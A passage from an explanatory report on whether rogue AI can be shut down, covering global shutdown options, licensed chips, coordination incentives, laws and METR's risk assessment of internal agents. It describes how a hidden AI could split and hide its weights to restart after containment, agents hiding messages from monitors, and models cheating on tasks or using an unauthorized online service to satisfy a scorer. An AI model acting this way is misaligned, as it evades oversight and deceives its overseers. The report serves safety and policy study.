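The previous measures all require knowing which machines to act on, so if copies are running on hijacked servers or private machines, investigators first have to find them. Two H100 chips, enough to run one of the models in Air and colleagues' experiments, draw roughly as much power as a portable heater, so an electricity company would not notice them. Officials also might not know who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played a US president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was responsible.

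Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that might work without a list of sites. He chose them because they could reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly on its own. He assumed an extreme case in which the AI is likely to spread globally and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

| Measure | Judged effectiveness | Collateral damage |
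|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions | Highly uncertain, because buildings shield electronics | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | Could slow the AI's spread, but would probably be incomplete and would not remove it | Severe disruption of finance, industry, public safety and the military |
| Specialized AI that attacks the rogue AI | More promising than the other two, but speculative | Less damage to infrastructure, but the new AI could also get out of control |

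#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per meter, but a windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold. Large data center buildings may therefore protect the chips inside quite well, while long power lines outside remain exposed.

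One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate.

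Even if the pulse worked, it might hurt people more than the AI. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover, while people would have lost much of the power and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer thinks that if officials knew where the targets were, they would probably do better to cut power to a data center or a region.

#### Internet shutdown

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. One is for large network companies to withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, but many of these companies are outside the United States. Another is for governments to attack the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This is more practical because nine of the twelve organizations that run the system's 13 root servers have headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of its records would keep most names working for about a day,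 and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

People could also disconnect the physical network. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some traffic, and copies of the system in the same country could still communicate with each other.

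None of these methods would delete any copies of the AI. People would still have to find and remove them, and they would have to organize the search without the internet.

#### Specialized AI

The last option is to release another program against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Either would need to break into computers at least as well as the rogue AI does.

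The hunter has one clear advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI has to steal computing power. But restrictions that keep the hunter under human control might make it too weak to win. Designers face a similar tradeoff with the vermin. A built-in off switch would let people remove the vermin afterward, but the rogue AI might use the same switch to disable them.

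Vermeer suggests combining the measures, starting with specialized AI, then shutting down the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort. He doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and plan a joint response in advance, because partners who had already agreed on what to do could act locally and quickly.

### Why containment is not enough

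Containment stops a system from doing further damage, but it may leave copies in place. If people restore the power and the network, those copies can start running again. Gruetzemacher therefore makes removal a separate stage that must come before the restrictions end.

He describes how an adversarial system might prepare for this. Before anyone contained it, the system could split its weights into pieces and hide them on many household devices. A small program could monitor the news for signs that the emergency was over, then reassemble the model and start it with instructions written in advance. The restarted model might run very slowly, but it would have information about why the previous attempt had failed.

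Nobody has seen an AI system do this, but a simpler version of the problem has already happened without any agent having to plan it. When OpenAI cleaned up after the Hugging Face attack, it missed material that another model later used in a break-in.

Removal is easier after an accident, because disabling the channel the agents used to coordinate may be enough. In either case, Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until investigators have checked them. The surest remedy is to leave the restrictions in place or replace the affected equipment, but he thinks governments would rarely accept the cost. Containment also does more damage the longer removal takes.

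### Chips that need a license to run

A chip could be built to stop working unless someone regularly gives it permission to keep running, so nobody would have to find it to switch it off. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a dead man's switch and argues that it is necessary because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip at an unknown location.

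In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits. Permission works as follows:

1. A circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns the result, which is the license.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks a part of the chip that every calculation needs.

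Nobody can reuse an old license because the number is new each time. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so even a brief power cut could stop a system until the authority approved a restart. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up only about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. To unlock a chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the parts they control.

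The secret key is a more attractive target, because a thief could use it to issue unlimited licenses, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes that several parties approve each use of the key, that different batches of chips have different keys, and that the authority keep backups in several places.

If a license expires within an hour, a network failure could shut down hospitals and banks. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore communications. But a rogue system could also keep running for days after the authority stopped renewing its license, far longer than OpenAI's agents needed to break into Hugging Face.

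Some proposals limit the amount of computation instead of the time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" that gives each chip a computing budget, so that nobody can complete a large training run without asking for more. This works better for limiting training than for stopping a running agent, because an agent uses so little computing that a budget large enough for ordinary business could keep it running for a long time.

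A license also applies to a chip, not to the model running on it. A company that doesn't know an agent is using its servers will keep renewing their licenses. The authority could refuse all renewals, but that would also stop all the legitimate work. Licenses are more useful against stolen or smuggled chips, whose holders have to request a license and may not be able to identify themselves.

Today's hardware is poorly suited to such a system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in comparable security features of Intel and AMD products, and notes that Nvidia's leading AI chips lack dedicated security modules. Petrie's circuits would go only into new chips, so the many chips already in use would still work without licenses. Axios reports that the think tank that proposed licensed chips in 2024 said countries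 would have to coordinate to put the mechanism into every cutting-edge chip.

### Does AI's need for infrastructure keep it stoppable?

All these difficulties might seem to miss a basic fact, which is that AI runs on large, expensive machines that people built and maintain. The argument that shutdown will remain possible can be set out in five steps:

1. An AI system needs a great deal of computing power to threaten a whole society.
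2. That much computing power requires large buildings, many chips and a large supply of electricity.
3. People can find such sites and identify their owners.
4. The owners or the authorities can cut the power or the network.
5. People can therefore stop any AI system that threatens society.

The essay *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector* makes this case more cautiously. It suggests that energy infrastructure could make large AI deployments easier to see, and that governments could require physical shutdown mechanisms. It also warns that companies could bypass grid controls by generating their own power.

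For one known data center, the argument is mostly right. The fourth step is the weak one, because US officials lack a quick legal procedure and generators can keep the site running. Governments could fix both problems with measures such as requiring a switch that disconnects the grid and the generators together, and deciding in advance who may order its use.

The argument also applies to several known sites if people can act at all of them before the copies move. That takes preparation, and shutting the sites down does more harm as more of society depends on them. A country that could safely switch off one data center might not be able to do the same with 20.

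The argument is much weaker when the sites are unknown, because the first two steps are doubtful. The rough formula used earlier gives about 500 chips for 10,000 agents. Those chips and their cooling would draw less than one megawatt, while the largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts. They could fit in an ordinary commercial building or be spread across many. Even a single copy with the right credentials could do serious harm.

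Dependence on physical infrastructure limits what hidden copies of an AI system could achieve. Copies scattered over private machines would have less computing power and slower connections than copies in a data center, and they would rely on people to make new chips and keep the power on. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system would need data centers, networks, robots, factories and power to survive and operate on a global scale. An AI that still needed people to run this infrastructure would have little chance of replacing them.

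Cutting off the power and networks that the copies need would be difficult, though, because people need them too. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends better reserves of food and medicine and more robust power supplies, so that a society could survive its own emergency measures and its leaders would be more willing to use them. He also describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still relies on computers that people can identify. A physical shutdown would be least disruptive and most likely to work then, although officials might still be trying to establish what had happened.

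## Whether companies and governments could agree on a shutdown in time

A company can stop its own agents without asking anyone. But if copies are running on several companies' machines, or several companies are building dangerous systems, a shutdown works only if they act together. Each may wait for the others to stop first, which adds to the intervention time.

### Emergency stop, pause and halt

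"Shutdown" can mean turning off one running system, interrupting the development of new ones, or stopping advanced AI work everywhere. Different people have to agree in each case, and for different reasons.

| | Emergency stop | Pause in development | Global halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | One running system | Work on stronger models, for weeks or months | Work on the most advanced AI, for years or decades |
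| Who has to act | The developer, the customer, whoever runs the machines | The leading developers, or a government with power over them | Every state that could build such AI |
| Typical trigger | Signs that the system is doing harm | A test result or accident that casts doubt on the next model | A judgment that nobody can yet build such AI safely |
| Time to act | Minutes to days | Weeks to months | Years of preparation |

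*The Law of Stop* describes a quick stop in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after training a filter to block a known way around the model's safeguards.

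Anthropic ran the service, so nobody else had to agree to the shutdown. But the order was much less effective at keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation. Anthropic objected that other public models could do comparable things, and those models stayed available.

Companies also interrupt their own development. Anthropic rolled back some of its training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to cheat. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, while other development continued. Both interruptions were limited and addressed the company's own problems. A long pause is harder because competitors could use it to get ahead.

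### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies are deciding whether to stop work on a more powerful model. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The other company stops | The other company continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

Two rival companies both do best if they stop together, because racing is dangerous. A company that stops alone does worst, because it gives up the profits and still faces the danger from its rival.

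If a company thinks the other company will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 4p on average. Continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so stopping is better only if p is above 2/3. Two companies that would both prefer a joint stop can end up racing because each is only 60% sure the other will stop.

If continuing alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the market, continuing is worth 2 + 3p and stopping is worth 4p, where p is the probability that the other company stops. Continuing is worth more for every possible p, so neither company stops, even though each would get 4 if both stopped and gets only 2 when both continue. A sincere promise from the other company doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival will stop still gets 5 by continuing and only 4 by stopping.

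The first version also gets harder with more companies. If one holdout is enough to make the pause fail, a company with four rivals needs all of them to stop. When each is independently 90% likely to stop, the chance that all four do is 66%, just below the 2/3 the company needs.

A company's incentive to continue while others pause depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. If they think an uncontrollable AI would kill everyone, including the winner of the race, they have little to gain by continuing alone. But a company that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's may want even more to win. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore help bring about a pause as much as an agreement could.

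### What verification and penalties change

If a company keeps working on its model despite the agreement, and inspectors find out early enough for the other company to restart, both get 2, the payoff from racing. A penalty, by contrast, lowers the payoff for any company that continues, whatever the other does. The table shows how sure a company has to be that its rival will stop before it will do the same.

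| | Continuing alone pays 3 | Continuing alone pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections or penalties | More than 67% | Never stops |
| Inspectors catch half of all cheating | More than 40% | More than 67% |
| Inspectors catch 90% of cheating | More than 10% | More than 11% |
| Penalty averaging 1.5 | More than 17% | More than 50% |
| Penalty averaging more than 2 | Always stops | Always stops |

Inspections make it harder to cheat and also safer to stop first. In the second game, nobody stops without inspections, but with even fairly poor ones, companies stop if they trust each other enough.

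A violator's average penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To average more than 2, a penalty must be above 4 if authorities catch half of all violators, and above 20 if they catch a tenth. Under the EU AI Act, a company that ignores an order to withdraw a general-purpose model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expected to win a whole market might pay the fine rather than withdraw its model.

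Real companies can also talk, watch each other and remember who cheated. This helps if they expect to need each other's cooperation again, but much less if they think the first to build a very powerful AI will win permanently. Checks also work better on large training runs than on copies of an AI that are already running, because those copies are much easier to hide.

### Why dependence deters shutdown

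An emergency stop can fail even when the switch works and only one company has to use it. Suppose a system might do 100 units of harm, and shutting it down would do 1 unit. A shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of the larger harm exceeds 1%. If hospitals and banks come to rely on the system and the harm from a shutdown rises to 30 units, the chance has to exceed 30%. Collecting enough evidence to show this takes longer, so dependence on the system delays the decision.

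The company that decides whether to shut a system down may bear most of the cost of a shutdown but little of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a shutdown would cost the company 30 and prevent damage of 100, of which the company would suffer only 20. The company would then lose less by letting the disaster happen.

Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* illustrates the pressure against a shutdown with the 2023 dispute at OpenAI. The board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back. Senior employees stood to lose multimillion-dollar payouts from a share sale. Shutting down a widely used AI would likewise immediately hurt identifiable employees, investors and customers. Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of an uncertain disaster, but if the shutdown succeeded, nobody could be sure it had been necessary.

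A reader of the essay concluded instead that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason. This criticism of the comparison is fair, since a board with evidence of a dangerous system would have had a better case. But early evidence is often ambiguous, and people can always find a reason to wait for more. Second Thoughts gives the example of NASA, which left a rocket on its launch pad in 2022 while managers hoped a storm would stay weak. By the time they knew it was a hurricane, it was too late to move the rocket.

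The essay's recommendations include giving the decision to an independent body, setting the criteria in advance and rehearsing the procedure. It also recommends keeping AI that might need shutting down out of critical systems, which is much harder now that companies have begun handing work to agents. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises businesses to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt operations around the world. Such plans could also help officials act earlier. If backup systems cut the harm from a shutdown from 30% to 5% of the harm from a disaster, officials could act at a 5% chance of disaster instead of waiting for 30%.

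### How often people stop harmful AI

For *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez searched a public database of AI incidents for cases in which a system was actually stopped. Two language models from rival companies separately classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements under a procedure fixed in advance. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of the incidents, and in 972 of those (80%) nothing interrupted the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

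Only 32 of the 241 stops came from an automatic cutoff inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers made the rest. For example, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after faulty flight-control software had contributed to two crashes.

Stops were more common for more autonomous systems:

| Type of system | Incidents | Share with a stop |
|---|---|---|
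| Not agentic | 883 | 18% |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% |

This does not mean that more autonomous systems are easier to stop. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely makes the news. Underreporting probably varies between kinds of system. Newspapers cover a regulator's suspension of a driverless taxi service, but an office that cancels a faulty agent's credential may tell nobody. Many of the less autonomous systems produced deepfakes or false information, which can cause harm before anyone reacts.

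Perez found that the pattern remained after adjusting for the type of harm, but the adjustment cannot correct for incidents missing from the database. The two models also agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it.

The data are also of little use for judging agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The data end in May 2026, and two-thirds of the incidents with highly autonomous systems involved physical harm, often from vehicles or robots. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, and one of those systems was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

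Perez also examined 632 cases in which a stop would have been possible but nobody had provided for it. In 506 of them, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. For highly autonomous systems, however, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. The finding about legal authority depends heavily on a decision to classify deepfakes as a legal problem, and the finding about highly autonomous systems is based on few incidents, only six of which involved software agents.

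### Who may order a stop

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. None provides for stopping a system in several places at once. Under the EU AI Act, a business that believes a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authorities, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running elsewhere.

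Companies have coordinated voluntarily before. When the Conficker worm began spreading across the internet in 2008, security firms, service providers and the registries that manage website names worked together to contain it. A participant later recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." The coalition could rely on goodwill partly because its members had little to gain from the worm, but an AI company asked to shut down its main product would have much more to lose.

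*The Law of Stop* proposes that whoever controls part of an agent's operation, such as the model, the servers or the connection to outside tools, must keep the ability to stop it. A regulator could order these parties to act in an emergency, but each order would expire after a short time unless renewed. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without AI. Some actions, such as deleting files or transferring money, would take effect only after a delay, so a late stop could still prevent some of them.

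### RAND's crisis exercise

Exercises can show what officials would lack in a crisis. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Participants played senior US national security officials responding to a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

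The participants did not yet know who had launched the attack, and the best responses to different attackers conflicted. They wanted to prepare for war if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. Mobilizing against China first could therefore make a joint shutdown impossible. The participants looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

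In all four runs, participants questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, which companies to call or what a shutdown would do to the public. They wanted backups for food, finance and health care, a communication channel with China set up in advance, and a way to shut down selected systems. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet links that everyone would use to coordinate.

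About two-thirds of the participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, and each session lasted only two hours. The exercise also assumed that the agents had already spread around the world, so it cannot show how likely that is. The exercise is better evidence that anyone coordinating a shutdown would have to invent the procedure during the crisis.

Somani and colleagues recommend doing much of this work beforehand. Governments and developers would agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. Developers would write procedures for raising the alarm and practice them regularly, and governments would consider making incident reports mandatory. Practice can shorten the time needed to decide, but a company that gains by continuing would still have the same incentive to continue.

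### MIRI's off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to be able to halt AI development before they agree on whether to do so. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this ability an off switch. They mean laws, institutions and monitoring equipment rather than a single device. Their reasoning has five parts:

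1. Companies are on course to build AI that far surpasses people at every mental task.
2. Nobody knows how to control such AI, so building it soon would probably lead to human extinction.
3. Researchers need time to solve this problem, possibly decades, and only a global, enforceable halt would provide it.
4. The means to enforce a halt could take years to build.
5. Governments should therefore start building them now, even without agreement that a halt is necessary.

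Someone who doubts the second claim could still accept the last one, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists who use AI. Like the options discussed earlier, the proposal has governments give something up now to keep a later choice open.

MIRI's 2026 *Summary* describes how governments might use the off switch. A disaster could persuade them to order a short pause to give them time to negotiate a lasting moratorium. They would track advanced chips, restrict the publication of methods that make training cheaper, and steer leading researchers toward safer work. Narrow AI, such as medical AI, could continue.

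A body with the power to stop any AI project could use it to suppress its rivals while exempting its friends. Barnett and Scher rate the plan's risk of locking the world into bad values or a lasting dictatorship as medium, although they rate its risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low. MIRI replies that any safe path requires fewer parties to control AI, and that the danger would be greater if one country had already won a race. Even if that comparison is right, the danger may not be small. Requiring several states to approve each use of the switch would spread the power but slow an emergency stop.

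Verification would probably become harder over time. The most advanced chips are easier to track today because few companies can make them, and MIRI acknowledges that this advantage would shrink if more companies learned how. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a secret project needs.

A halt would also delay the benefits of AI, a drawback that Barnett and Scher list. A halt of several decades would be far longer than the delay Bostrom's calculations typically favor, and many people alive today would lose their chance at a cure. MIRI's case for a long halt therefore depends on the risk staying very high without one, or on giving weight to future generations.

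Barnett and Scher also consider a scenario in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. In the game, this threat is a penalty that needs no treaty. Barnett and Scher rate the scenario's risk of war as high, and each state would have to know what the others were building.

### Britain's refusal and the American bills

In September 2026, members of the House of Lords asked the British government for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused within days. The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government's reason was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government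 Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathized with the British parliament's decision to reject an AI off switch. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that he thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and the operators of the infrastructure behind them cooperated.

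The government's reason is a good argument against a British attempt to halt AI development or to stop an attack by agents running abroad, but a weaker one against an emergency stop at home. If a faulty agent were changing records in British hospitals, cutting off its access would protect patients even if the same model kept running in other countries.

In October the British government asked Parliament for different powers. A new clause in a cybersecurity bill would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalize companies that refuse, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that extra rules could delay access to them. A country that depends on foreign models has less power to threaten the companies that make them, because a company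 could respond by leaving.

More of the leading companies are under the jurisdiction of United States courts. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident, and an appeal would not suspend the order. *The Law of Stop* notes that the bill does not cover the companies that supply the chips and power. McEachran describes two more bills from September, one of which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling agents. None of the three had become law by early October.

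### Company promises and international statements

Company leaders have also asked for limits on the race. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies and shared checkpoints that no company would pass until it met agreed conditions. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. A White House accord later that month recommended internal controls and outside audits but did not address stopping a system.

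Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which calls for legislation that would let governments block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A legal requirement would address the problem in the two-company game, because each company would know that its American rivals faced the same penalties, but it would not bind companies beyond the reach of American law.

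Critics with opposing views attacked the plan and its author. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Signatories of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

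Anthropic's current policy describes three situations its competitors might be in and commits the company to delay "as needed" in two of them. A company might prefer such a conditional promise because, in the game, stopping alone has the worst payoff. But when a company drops an unconditional promise, its rivals have less reason to expect it to stop, so they are less likely to stop themselves.

International agreements remain voluntary. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate." The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and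 Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help companies notice an emergency sooner, but a promise without inspections or penalties does little to change what a company or country would gain or lose by pausing.

Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain intends to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

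## How developers and outside evaluators judge the risk of their systems

Companies and governments need to know how dangerous a system is before they can agree to stop it. Developers hold most of the evidence, and they could lose a product over a bad result. Lawmakers have therefore begun to require risk assessments, and a few outside evaluators now work inside the companies to check those assessments.

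### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A complete answer is a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences.

Multiplying each scenario's likelihood by its consequence and adding up the results hides important differences between scenarios. Suppose a hospital's agent has a one-in-two chance each year of misfiling some records, which staff can fix in 100 hours, and a 1-in-500 chance of destroying all the records and their backup, which would take 25,000 hours to rebuild. Both scenarios average 50 hours of work a year. The hospital could tolerate the misfiling, but patients might die while it rebuilt its records. Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept the whole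 list of scenarios, and suggested adding an entry for everything nobody had thought of, because no list is complete.

For each scenario, people who assess an AI system typically go through five steps:

1. They describe how the harm would come about. For example, an agent inside an AI company might secretly start extra copies of a model.
2. They test whether the model can do each thing the scenario requires, such as setting up a server and hiding the bill.
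3. They look for a tendency to misbehave in this way, both in tests and in records of real use.
4. They check whether safeguards, such as limited permissions and monitoring, would prevent the harm or stop it in time.
5. They judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

With exact numbers, they could multiply:

chance of harm = chance that the model is able × chance that it tries, if able × chance that safeguards fail, if it tries

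Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, where 0.1 is the chance that safeguards fail to stop an attempt, gives an overall chance of one in 1,000. But safeguards that stop 90% of clumsy attempts might stop only half of the attempts by a model that is good at hiding what it does, which would raise the overall chance to one in 200. Assessors seldom have numbers they trust, so they usually describe the risk as "low" or "very low" instead.

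### Thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must take further measures, such as adding safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity is one example. It is fairly easy to check whether a model has reached a threshold, but that doesn't settle whether the system is safe. Good safeguards may prevent a model above the threshold from doing harm, and a less capable model could still be dangerous if it has the access to change every hospital computer in a country.

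A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given use. Its writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can see which evidence the conclusion depends on. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written safety cases. A safety case for a model that answers customers' questions would not cover the same model with access to its developer's chips.

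The easiest safety case to make is that a model is too weak to cause the harm. Once that is no longer true, the developer has to argue that the model would not try or that safeguards would stop it, and both claims need much more evidence. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. A company that runs a million sessions could still see almost 3,000 failures, even if the tests matched real use.

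### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess several systemic risks, including loss of control, and to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, which comes close to a safety case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code also requires qualified, independent outside evaluators. There are exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

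California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and summarize their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any.

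Illinois's SB 315 goes further, according to Charnock and colleagues, by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Such an audit can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but a company with weak rules could still pass.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses what AI agents could get away with inside the companies that build them. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also supplied unpublished information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving. METR wrote a private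 report for each company, agreed with that company on which unpublished facts to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would survive attempts to find it and shut it down.

METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The challenges included hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did best when they could easily check their progress, and could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much worse at strategy and concealment. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes agents that tried to hide messages from AI monitors by writing them in Base64, a standard encoding that the monitors could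 read just as easily. METR also had 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

The evidence about agents' motives came mostly from cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. Companies report much lower rates because models cheat most on tasks that are very hard or impossible. In another case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account that had run out of credit. The model reasoned that the scorer would look only at the output, so it used a free AI service it found online instead. An agent that behaves like this might start a rogue deployment to get more computing power for its task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term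 power.

Agents also had some opportunity, because they often have the same permissions as the employee who runs them. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious model. 80,000 Hours reports that ordinary cloud jobs could have given an agent enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. Stealing the weights would have been harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them. The companies' monitors caught many real cases of harmful behavior, but the monitors varied in quality, and an attacker could disable or fool them.

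METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected agents to become substantially more capable of rogue deployment within months.

The reassuring half of this conclusion depends on the company investigating warning signs, but OpenAI's staff noticed them several times before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue or restart. The attack supports METR's expectation of rapid change, because hundreds of agents kept a joint project going for days only four months after the assessment ended.

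METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 but had apparently not published a second report by late November. Its *Updates* page listed none at that point, though this is weak evidence because the page also omits the first report. There was no news coverage of a second report either.

### Silent exits and good relations

A company could leave METR's pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

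METR disclosed all this itself and explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader of the summary commented that METR needs those relationships more than the companies need its evaluations.

METR replies that it stands by its conclusions despite these compromises. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, and METR wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments. The reply is fairly convincing about the main finding, which was unflattering to the companies, but less so about the omissions. A regulator could not tell from the public report which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

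### Anthropic's sabotage reports

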